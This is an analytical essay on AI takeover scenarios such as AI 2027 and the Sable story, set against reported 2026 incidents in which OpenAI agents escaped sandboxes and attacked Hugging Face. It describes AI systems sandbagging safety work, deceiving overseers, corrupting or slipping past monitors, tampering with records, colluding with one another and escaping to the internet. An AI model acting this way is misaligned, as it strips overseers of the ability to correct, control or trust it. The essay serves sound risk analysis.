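# How much human cooperation AI loss-of-control scenarios assume

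## What takeover scenarios are, and where people act in them

An AI takeover scenario is a written account, usually set a few years ahead, of how AI systems could gain decisive power over human institutions. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks written for governments. Since 2025, several writers have published more detailed scenarios that run almost month by month and include fictional companies, committee votes and robot production figures.

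These stories are detailed enough to show where the AI succeeds through its own ability and where it succeeds because a person approved a budget, sold a chip, installed a machine or ignored a warning. General arguments about powerful AI leave this vague. A human step is one that happens only if some person acts, or fails to act, in a particular way. How many human steps a story contains, and how it would change if people acted differently, matters for how worried to be and what to do about it.

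### Control, takeover and takeoff

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop AI systems. Published definitions agree on this but differ on how permanent the loss must be. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is looser. It covers any risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which would include a temporary loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition in its survey of definitions.

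Loss of control can be active or passive. It is active when AI systems resist control, for instance by hiding what they do or disabling the software that monitors them. It is passive when people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them because the decisions have become too opaque, complex or fast to follow. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that competition and trust push people towards that delegation.

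Researchers have mostly studied active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and left passive loss of control out of their scope. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", but that evidence comes from models released up to mid-2025, which later systems have surpassed. They also assessed only what AI systems can do and tend to do, looking for eight properties that include deception, persuasion and self-preservation but not people's willingness to cooperate.

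Active loss of control also involves people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for it: systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those capabilities, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The third condition requires human action, since "humans must deploy such systems" where they have, or can gain, the access to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and cases in which AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence.

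A takeover is a narrower event than a loss of control. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human institutions, whether against human will or with it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writers on the subject for never saying what control is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The paper also points out that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so a company might lose control of its model while a government could still cut the power to the building. The definition is too broad for judging takeover stories, since by the paper's own account people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. The distinction between levels is still useful, because many stories depend on whether a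 state could do what a developer no longer can.

Takeoff is a period of very fast growth in AI capability, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company builds an AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027 and one that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task by December. The company's progress on algorithms speeds up to four times the normal pace, then ten, then fifty. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the whole sequence could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. At fifty times the normal pace, the company does roughly a year's worth of research in the week it takes to convene a committee. A writer describing a fast takeoff therefore has to assume little about people except that they react slowly, while one describing a slow takeoff has to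 explain why thousands of people carried on for years as the warnings accumulated.

Friction is anything in procurement, law, institutions or physical production that delays a step or gives someone the chance to refuse it. *AI 2027* contains a fair amount of friction, though none of it stops the AI in the story. The Pentagon wants the company's AI, but its purchasing rules slow the integration, and new medicines still need approval from the American drug regulator. Inside the company, an AI workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each running at thirty times human speed, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding is just one part of research and more coding brings diminishing returns.

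### What a scenario is for

These stories are meant to be read as possible futures rather than as forecasts of each event, so one unlikely event is not enough reason to reject them. Kokotajlo and colleagues aim for predictive accuracy, but they describe their text as "one of many possible futures" and say that they are not particularly attached to it. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped the result and wrote it again. They call the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They argue that it is still useful, as gaming out a war over Taiwan is for military planners, because a writer who has to fill in the whole picture notices connections they would miss when arguing in the abstract.

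They also acknowledge that the later part of the scenario is less certain. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test results. After that, the writers are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The year in the title was their single most likely date for human-level AI when the scenario was published. Their median dates were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they pushed the forecast back by about a year and a half.

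Later stories from the same circle treat the plot of *AI 2027* as one of several possibilities. *AI 2027* has a single dominant American company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two rivals only a month behind, because the real industry looked more like that at the start of 2026. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* replaces the scheming AI with a scheming executive, and describes itself as one of a few plausible stories that seem about equally likely.

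If a scenario needs people to take ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the steps are independent, the whole chain has about a 35 per cent chance. Most published scenarios need more than ten. But independence is doubtful. In *AI 2027*, fear of losing a race with China drives most of the important decisions, so a reader who accepts the first should find the rest more likely. A refused step may also have a substitute. Showing that one official would probably have said no therefore weakens that particular plot, but it is weak evidence against AI takeover in general. Finding a step that recurs across scenarios and has no substitute would be much stronger evidence.

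Scenarios are also limited by their length. A writer who covers a year in a few pages has to leave out nearly everything people do, starting with the ordinary compliance of people who are not characters. For example, a scenario may mention a new factory but not the people who connected it to the grid.

### Six scenarios

The scenarios below run, roughly, from the one in which people do most of the work to the one in which they do least.

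*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose power without any AI needing to plot against them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well in large part because they depend on human work and thought. Once machines do that work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in the others, as when AI-powered companies spend their profits on shaping policy. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

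In the race ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the fictional company OpenBrain automates its own research and then finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. An oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials and uses the rivalry with China to secure a vast robot-factory programme. The American and Chinese AIs then use a peace agreement to hide a private deal, and the system they jointly create kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

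In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the incident, sketched a takeover path the following month that starts inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents first set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI that run without the developer's knowledge or control. They compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit each newer, more capable model, while the company keeps supplying computing power and hands over more and more of its work. By the time the group controls the company in practice, governments and armed forces may also depend on the company's systems, and the group can seize hard power.

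*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) also begins in a company, in early 2025. The company's AI, U3, is developed through a loop in which models train their successors, and it soon automates the firm's research. People worry about its goals and about reasoning they cannot read, but the firm continues because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 pretends to cooperate, becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human) and covertly gains control of its creators' infrastructure.

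Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the fictional AI Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on mathematics, and Sable withholds a proof to avoid unwelcome attention. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and replace the company's smaller commercial model with one Sable designed. Sable builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows in several waves. The book gives Sable some abilities that current models lack, such as a single mind spread across all those processors. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video retelling, replaces that single mind with many separate copies of something closer to a current language model, on the view that the danger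 does not depend on a breakthrough in design.

Yudkowsky's older story, from 2022, is meant to need the least human help. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make biological molecules to order, then persuades or pays an unwitting person to mix the products. The mixture assembles itself into a microscopic factory, whose descendants spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. The AI still needs a company to fill the order and a person to do the mixing.

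### Five kinds of human step

People act in very different settings in these scenarios, but almost everything they do falls into one of five categories.

- Authorising: someone with the power to refuse gives permission. OpenBrain's leaders grant Agent-5 more autonomy over weapons research and lobbying.
- Supplying: someone provides money, chips, electricity, materials or a service. A firm in Yudkowsky's 2022 story makes the molecules that the AI has ordered.
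- Labouring: someone does physical or skilled work that the AI cannot yet do. Displaced office workers build Agent-5's factories.
- Overlooking: someone receives a warning, or could easily find one, and does nothing effective about it. U3's developers cannot read its reasoning and carry on regardless.
- Deferring: someone lets the AI's judgement stand in for their own. By 2028 in *AI 2027* the authorities almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends.

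Authorising and deferring can look alike from outside, since both end with the AI doing what it proposed. But an official who authorises makes a dated, signed decision that a colleague can contest. Deferring is a habit, and once it has set in there may be no decision left to contest. Similar events can also fall under different headings depending on what people do. A board that reads a safety memo and votes to proceed has authorised something, while a board that never opens the memo has overlooked it.

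Overlooking and deferring are easier for an AI to obtain than the other three, because they require only that nobody interrupt. They are also the hardest to count, because writers usually mention the investors who paid for a factory but rarely the inspector who did not visit it.

### Three questions for every step

The steps people take in a scenario can be stated or silent. A stated step is one the writer describes, perhaps with a reason why the person complied. A silent step is one the writer leaves out but that must have happened for the next event to be possible. Most silent steps are things people do every day without thinking, such as delivering goods that a customer has paid for, so leaving them out doesn't prove that the story is weak. However, nobody has yet argued that the person would take the step.

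An AI could obtain human cooperation through honest usefulness, deception, payment or threats, and what might prevent this depends on the method. Deception fails if someone exposes it in time, payments leave records, and threats give their targets a reason to call for help. Honest usefulness is harder to counter, because an AI that really does design better medicines and write better plans gives people sound reasons to rely on it, and those reasons will hold up under investigation. *AI 2027* relies heavily on honest usefulness. It deliberately avoids giving the AI any superhuman power to talk people out of their convictions, and it maintains that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

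If people withheld the step, another supplier, another country, a machine, theft or force might replace it. A story may use a step only because it is the easiest route. For example, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that it has no need to, since the company will keep trusting it with more responsibility as long as it looks loyal. The plot doesn't need to establish whether it could have escaped. Substitutes also tend to require human steps of their own. An AI that steals money because no investor will fund it still has to find someone who will sell it machinery.

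The questions can be applied to a passage from the race ending, set in 2028. Agent-5 has persuaded the American military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs are making the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones for new factories, where AI does the planning and the usual rules do not apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Displaced workers come for very high pay and take instructions from Agent-5 through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

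The scenario describes four human steps. Governments authorise the zones and waive the rules, investors supply the money, workers supply the labour, and the same workers defer to Agent-5 on every detail of construction. The scenario also depends on steps it doesn't mention. Power companies must connect the sites, toolmakers and chip firms must deliver, and the owners of existing factories must let them be converted. It also assumes that no court suspends the waiver, and that nobody with the standing to object changes anything by asking what else a million robots a month could be used for.

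The AIs secure human cooperation by a mix of means. Workers and investors cooperate for money, and the early investors become trillionaires. The governments' consent is harder to classify. Agent-5 conceals its purpose, but the scenario does not make its warning about Chinese weapons false, and an intelligence analyst who checked its factual claims might well have confirmed them. By 2029 the United States and China both have large numbers of new weapons, partly because each listened to an AI that told it to hurry.

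The human help in this passage varies in how easily it could be replaced. Money looks easy to replace, since a government that believes it faces a military emergency can pay for factories itself. *AI 2027* gives only a partial answer for labour. It estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if fully autonomous, and faster while it can trade with the human economy, so losing human help at that stage would mean delay. The estimate does not cover the first months, when the robots that might replace the workers have not been built and people must staff the converted factories that make the first ones. Permission is the hardest to replace. In the story, Agent-5 considers an open coup in late 2027 but prefers to work through existing institutions, because humans could probably still shut it down.

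That last detail affects where to place the point of no return, the moment after which people could no longer stop the AI even if they all tried. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control of their future. None of the zones exists at that date, so the loss of control can't depend on robots. It depends on officials who rely on Agent-5 for hours every day, and on a monitoring system that Agent-5 has corrupted so that damning evidence never reaches them. Readers who find that degree of capture believable can accept the date, but those who think one clear piece of evidence might still get through, and that a few generals would act on it, have reason to place the point of no return later, perhaps in the month when the factories can run without their workers. Until then, people would still have a chance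 to stop the AI by refusing to issue permits, make deliveries or work shifts in the zones.

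## Company leaders who fund the work and vote to continue

In *AI 2027*, the leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain make five decisions that help the AI gain power. They pay for its computers, put each new model to work inside the company, and let Agent-4 run the company's security. After a warning, they vote to keep using Agent-4, and they later give its successor wider powers. *AI 2027* describes the last two decisions at much greater length than the first three.

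### The early permissions

The scenario assumes that OpenBrain can get the money it needs. In 2026 its computing costs $40 billion a year and its revenue is $35 billion, so someone has to cover a $5 billion gap as well as salaries. No director or investor in the story asks what the spending is for, even though the company plans to build AI that speeds up AI research and so beat both China and its American competitors. The scenario leaves this assumption unstated, but it is easy to believe because investors routinely fund technology firms that lose money.

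OpenBrain's leaders also permit the use of its models inside the company. In January 2027 the safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped and wanted to survive, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The leaders respond by keeping Agent-2 from the public, but they use it for research, as they wanted to anyway, and that research produces Agent-3. The company has also promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. It defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the British learn nothing about the most important models, which are used only internally.

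Tests of Agent-3's honesty are inconclusive. Its good behaviour could equally mean that it has absorbed its rules or that it is biding its time. The prevailing attitude at OpenBrain is that anyone who objects must prove the danger. Fewer people are also left to object after May, when the company's Pentagon contract begins to require security clearances and OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might leak.

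The story mentions in one sentence, in hindsight, that Agent-4 was in effect made head of cybersecurity. It shows nobody proposing or approving the appointment. There are decent reasons for it, since Agent-4 hacks better than any human and Chinese spies stole a copy of Agent-2 in February. A sceptical security chief could have kept Agent-4 out and relied on Agent-3 and human staff, accepting a higher risk of theft. The drawback becomes clear only in the autumn, when the company has to think about restraining the system that guards its own computers.

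### The 6–4 vote

In September 2027 Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks (research on making AI behave as intended). This suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, though the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team circulates a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even a less capable one. While the leadership hesitates, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*.

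The company then comes under strong outside pressure to stop. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments including China's demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. The chief executive feigns neutrality and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Some quick fixes remove the warning signs without addressing their cause.

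There are reasonable arguments for continuing. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind, and the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Stopping safely would seem to require either sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or reaching a last-minute treaty, and the committee considers both extreme. Commercial gain is less visible in this debate, but it shaped an earlier one. In July OpenBrain released a cheaper version of Agent-3 after its American rivals began to catch up, although preliminary tests by outside evaluators suggested that the model could help amateurs design biological weapons.

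Still, two members changing their minds would have reversed the result. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee has the same evidence and faces the same rival, but makes the opposite choice. It cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. To protect the American lead, the government moves rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from about 20 to 50 per cent. People stay in control, but a very small group holds most of the power.

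The comparison makes the vote look decisive, but the way the writers built the two endings limits how much it can prove. They wrote the race ending as the course they found most plausible, and the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control if the committee had chosen differently. The slowdown ending therefore shows a refusal that works without estimating how likely a refusal is to work. It also depends on officials taking over the computing of unwilling companies within weeks.

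### Agent-5's new powers

Fear of China explains the October vote well but the later approvals rather poorly. In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally "after some debate", and Agent-5 soon shows the committee prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy. It could optimise power plants and data centres, develop profitable products, lobby the government and carry out cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain grants the autonomy. OpenBrain leaves the monitoring system in place, though Agent-5 designed much of that system and is trying to sabotage it.

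DeepCent has now slipped to three months behind. China's leader, frightened by his experts' case that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the President agrees with them. They had continued in October because their lead was narrow, and in November they want to continue because it is wider. Leaders who expect to win often refuse to settle. But China is now offering the treaty that looked so unlikely at the time of the vote, so a reader who accepted the first decision has fair grounds to doubt the second.

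In *AI 2027*, people could probably still "pull the plug" in December 2027, so Agent-5 needs the committee's goodwill. The scenario requires it to have a lobbyist's skill, which seems enough because the committee already wants to believe that things are fine. But lobbyists usually face opponents with their own evidence. Agent-5 needs to do little persuading because the scenario assumes it has already kept any evidence that might alarm the committee from appearing, which no lobbyist could have arranged.

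Tabletop exercises, in which people play the executives and officials, are one way to check whether a committee would behave like this. The scenario's writers ran their own exercises, but the scenario doesn't report how often players chose to continue. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a similar exercise about competing AI companies and states. It describes races that destabilise play, and international agreements that players repeatedly reach and then struggle to make robust. These findings are broadly consistent with the scenario, but they don't show whether a committee would vote to continue. Players also have no shares or jobs to lose, and they usually know that the game is about AI risk.

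### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's executives faced a similar choice after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone added roughly a fifth to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

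OpenBrain usually makes objectors prove the danger, but one of OpenAI's new rules puts the burden of proof on its teams instead. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The second pause followed a smaller breach. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task, with no permission to use the internet, found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. The queries went through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web names into numerical addresses (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing news site 千龙网 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run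 for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, while ChatGPT stayed open to the public.

Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A few days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is cleared for public release based on a safety case showing that it would always refuse malicious requests, but nobody has made the case that Agent-5 itself is safe.

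The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access before it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company also had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

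Leaders who want to stop a model also need a switch that works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job running a model and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds start when a person or team decides to intervene, so the system lets people carry out a refusal faster but doesn't make them more likely to refuse.

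These pauses count against the bleakest reading of *AI 2027*. A company in a close commercial race stopped work on its best models twice in three months and accepted the cost. But both times an agent had already gone somewhere it should not have, and had left records of doing so. OpenBrain's committee has only odd test results and some probes that might be wrong. The September problem was a hole in a network filter, which engineers can find, close and test, so everyone knew roughly what would end the pause. There is no obvious test that would clear a model suspected of deceiving its makers, and executives may be slower to begin a pause they don't know how to end. OpenAI's hold on its largest run, which depended on evidence of alignment, is closer to what OpenBrain's safety team wanted. The amount of evidence the company demanded before lifting that hold would be a better guide to the fictional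 vote than either pause.

Both pauses ended with more safety training and closer monitoring, much the same measures that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes, except that OpenAI paused before adopting them. OpenAI still had a commercial motive to continue. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the first pause, the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The rating means Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Ten days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

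### What a rival's lead is worth

OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days. OpenBrain leads DeepCent by about two months at the time of the vote, so it could have paused for that long and still been about five weeks ahead. Fear of losing the race is therefore a poor argument against a short pause in this scenario. It is a better argument against the safety team's request to go back to an older model and design a new one, with no date for finishing. The argument is also stronger when rivals are closer. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, they are only a month behind, so a 25-day pause would use up nearly the whole lead.

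Not all of OpenAI's competitors paused when it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. By late September, 千龙网 had reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, after some of its models reached outside systems during security tests. Events at Anthropic seem to have prompted this partial slowdown more than OpenAI's example did.

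Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, and Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. By December the company was proposing shared rules that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before its systems passed agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning, which was that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenBrain's executives use the same fact to argue for continuing. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would pass the check.

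In these scenarios, a rival therefore gives executives a reason to approve the next step. If they refuse anyway, the rival can take that step itself some months later, so one company's refusal looks like a weak safeguard unless the company spends the time it gains on something its rivals will also adopt.

### Whether the staff could refuse instead

Executives can approve a plan that their own employees then decline to carry out. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The fictional company OpenBrain illustrates this, since it keeps Agent-2 and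 Agent-4 in-house and both do their damage from there by speeding up research. The Axios report shows that people inside these companies share the worries of the fictional safety team, but it does not show that they can win a vote.

The researchers' bargaining power depends on how much they still contribute. In June 2027, when OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at ten times the normal pace, *AI 2027* estimates that removing all the human researchers would slow research by 50 per cent. A walkout would still leave the company progressing several times faster than any company without such AI. By September the humans can barely follow the work, and a walkout would presumably slow it much less.

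In October 2026 the real figures looked more favourable to the staff. Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. A change counts towards the 88 per cent however small the human contribution was, so the figure doesn't show how far research would slow if people left. It suggests, though, that a company whose engineers refused to work on a model would have struggled to continue. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees use their power once, in October 2027, when their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. The chief executive then steers the committee towards keeping Agent-4.

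## Operators who see a warning and carry on

Executives can act on a warning only if someone below them notices it, believes it and passes it on. Takeover scenarios usually assume that one of these steps fails, and at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 all three failed within eight weeks.

### Ignored memos and silent alarms

The fictional company in *AI 2027* gets plenty of warnings. Before the October vote, its less worried researchers argue that the probes and safety tests are prone to false positives, and that Agent-4 could hardly do much harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure data centre. After the vote, the older AIs keep flagging some of Agent-4's lies as suspicious. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 claims that the work is beyond human understanding and gives needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team adds more memos to the "giant pile of urgent memos and warnings" that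 the company already ignores. Officials and executives had agreed in August to have an emergency system to shut down data centres where anything suspicious turned up, but nobody uses it in the race ending.

By the end of 2027, the public also dismisses the latest critics as Luddites, because people remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock-market crashes, and none of those disasters happened.

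Galvanic, the company in the Sable story, gets no warning on the night of Sable's sixteen-hour run. It has about half a dozen methods for keeping its AIs from escaping, all of which worked on earlier models. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's reasoning changes so much in the first hour that the monitors no longer reliably recognise a thought about escape. The trick that should have raised an alarm "fails to fire", in the book's words as quoted by AI in Context. The next morning the engineers are pleased with the mathematics and train Sable further on it, which reinforces the thoughts that Sable wanted its future versions to have.

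Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless treat Galvanic as careless. On the book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they describe the moment when the company keeps going despite the warning signs as "in a sense, the point of no return". They concede that this carelessness is one of the weakest points in the story, since a paranoid enough company would have shut Sable down. They defend it as realistic, but admit that it also made the story easier to write. On another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that they had Galvanic use AI supervisors and honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave) so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies.

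If the engineers saw warning signs before the run and started it anyway, more cautious engineers could have prevented the disaster. Caution that night would have made little difference if the monitors stayed silent, and the plot relies mostly on that silence. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn companies against trying cleverer and cleverer fixes until the warning signs stop appearing, which is roughly what OpenBrain does after its vote.

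In Clymer's story, people at the company are always worried about U3, so there is never a particular day when anyone has to respond to that worry.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

Other agents had misbehaved before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what the company's staff saw and did from May onwards.

In mid-May, agents in training began using an internal server as a message board for one another, which OpenAI had never intended. On 26 May, agents also used the server to get onto the internet, against the rules. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the internet access, but OpenAI's timeline lists no response.

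On Saturday 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a target program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for this test to measure the agents' full ability. The responders found that the agents were using a server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept using it for another week.

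Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and it went down. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that the agents had taken over the server at administrator level. They took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had closed the holes they knew about, brought a rebuilt server online and told the software's maker about the flaw. The incident response leaders still didn't realise that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered.

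OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC, agents were back on the internet, and by the next afternoon they had a new message board. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later studied the board's activity and counted roughly 1,200 agents on it by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

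The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

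OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, while a separate group of agents was breaking into the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Over those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and created another administrator account. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

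The alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and so did most of the attack. That may be a coincidence, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation. The counts of agents and messages therefore have independent support, but the account of what staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI. That account includes the advice of 27 June, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent.

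### Where the warnings stopped

No alarm alerted OpenAI's staff during the attack on Hugging Face. The company already used AI to monitor its agents' written reasoning, but mainly when employees used the agents for coding, not in research runs like these. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

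Anyone who had read the agents' reasoning would have understood it. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained successful tampering, all of it small in scale. But in the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This failure was therefore easier to fix than Galvanic's. Galvanic already had a monitor, but Sable's thinking had changed too much for it to work.

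Responders received the alarm of 27 June but misjudged it, although most of the important facts were available to them. They seem to have been satisfied with the explanation that a hacking test was producing hacking. The explanation was true, but the test called for agents to break into their assigned targets, and the server was not one of them.

Other people read the signs correctly, but their understanding didn't reach the leaders handling the outage. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders identified it again on 27 June. A week later, the leaders didn't know what it meant. It isn't clear who told whom, so some of them may have heard about the board and missed its significance. If they had understood it, they would have found it much harder to justify restarting the tests on 7 July. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called the decision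 to continue testing in a compromised environment "reckless".

OpenAI repaired the server but then restarted the same test with agents that were still inclined to cheat on it. The restart can reasonably be defended, because responders had found the holes, closed them and informed the software's maker, as security teams normally do after a break-in. But those steps don't stop an attacker who still has access to the system from looking for another hole.

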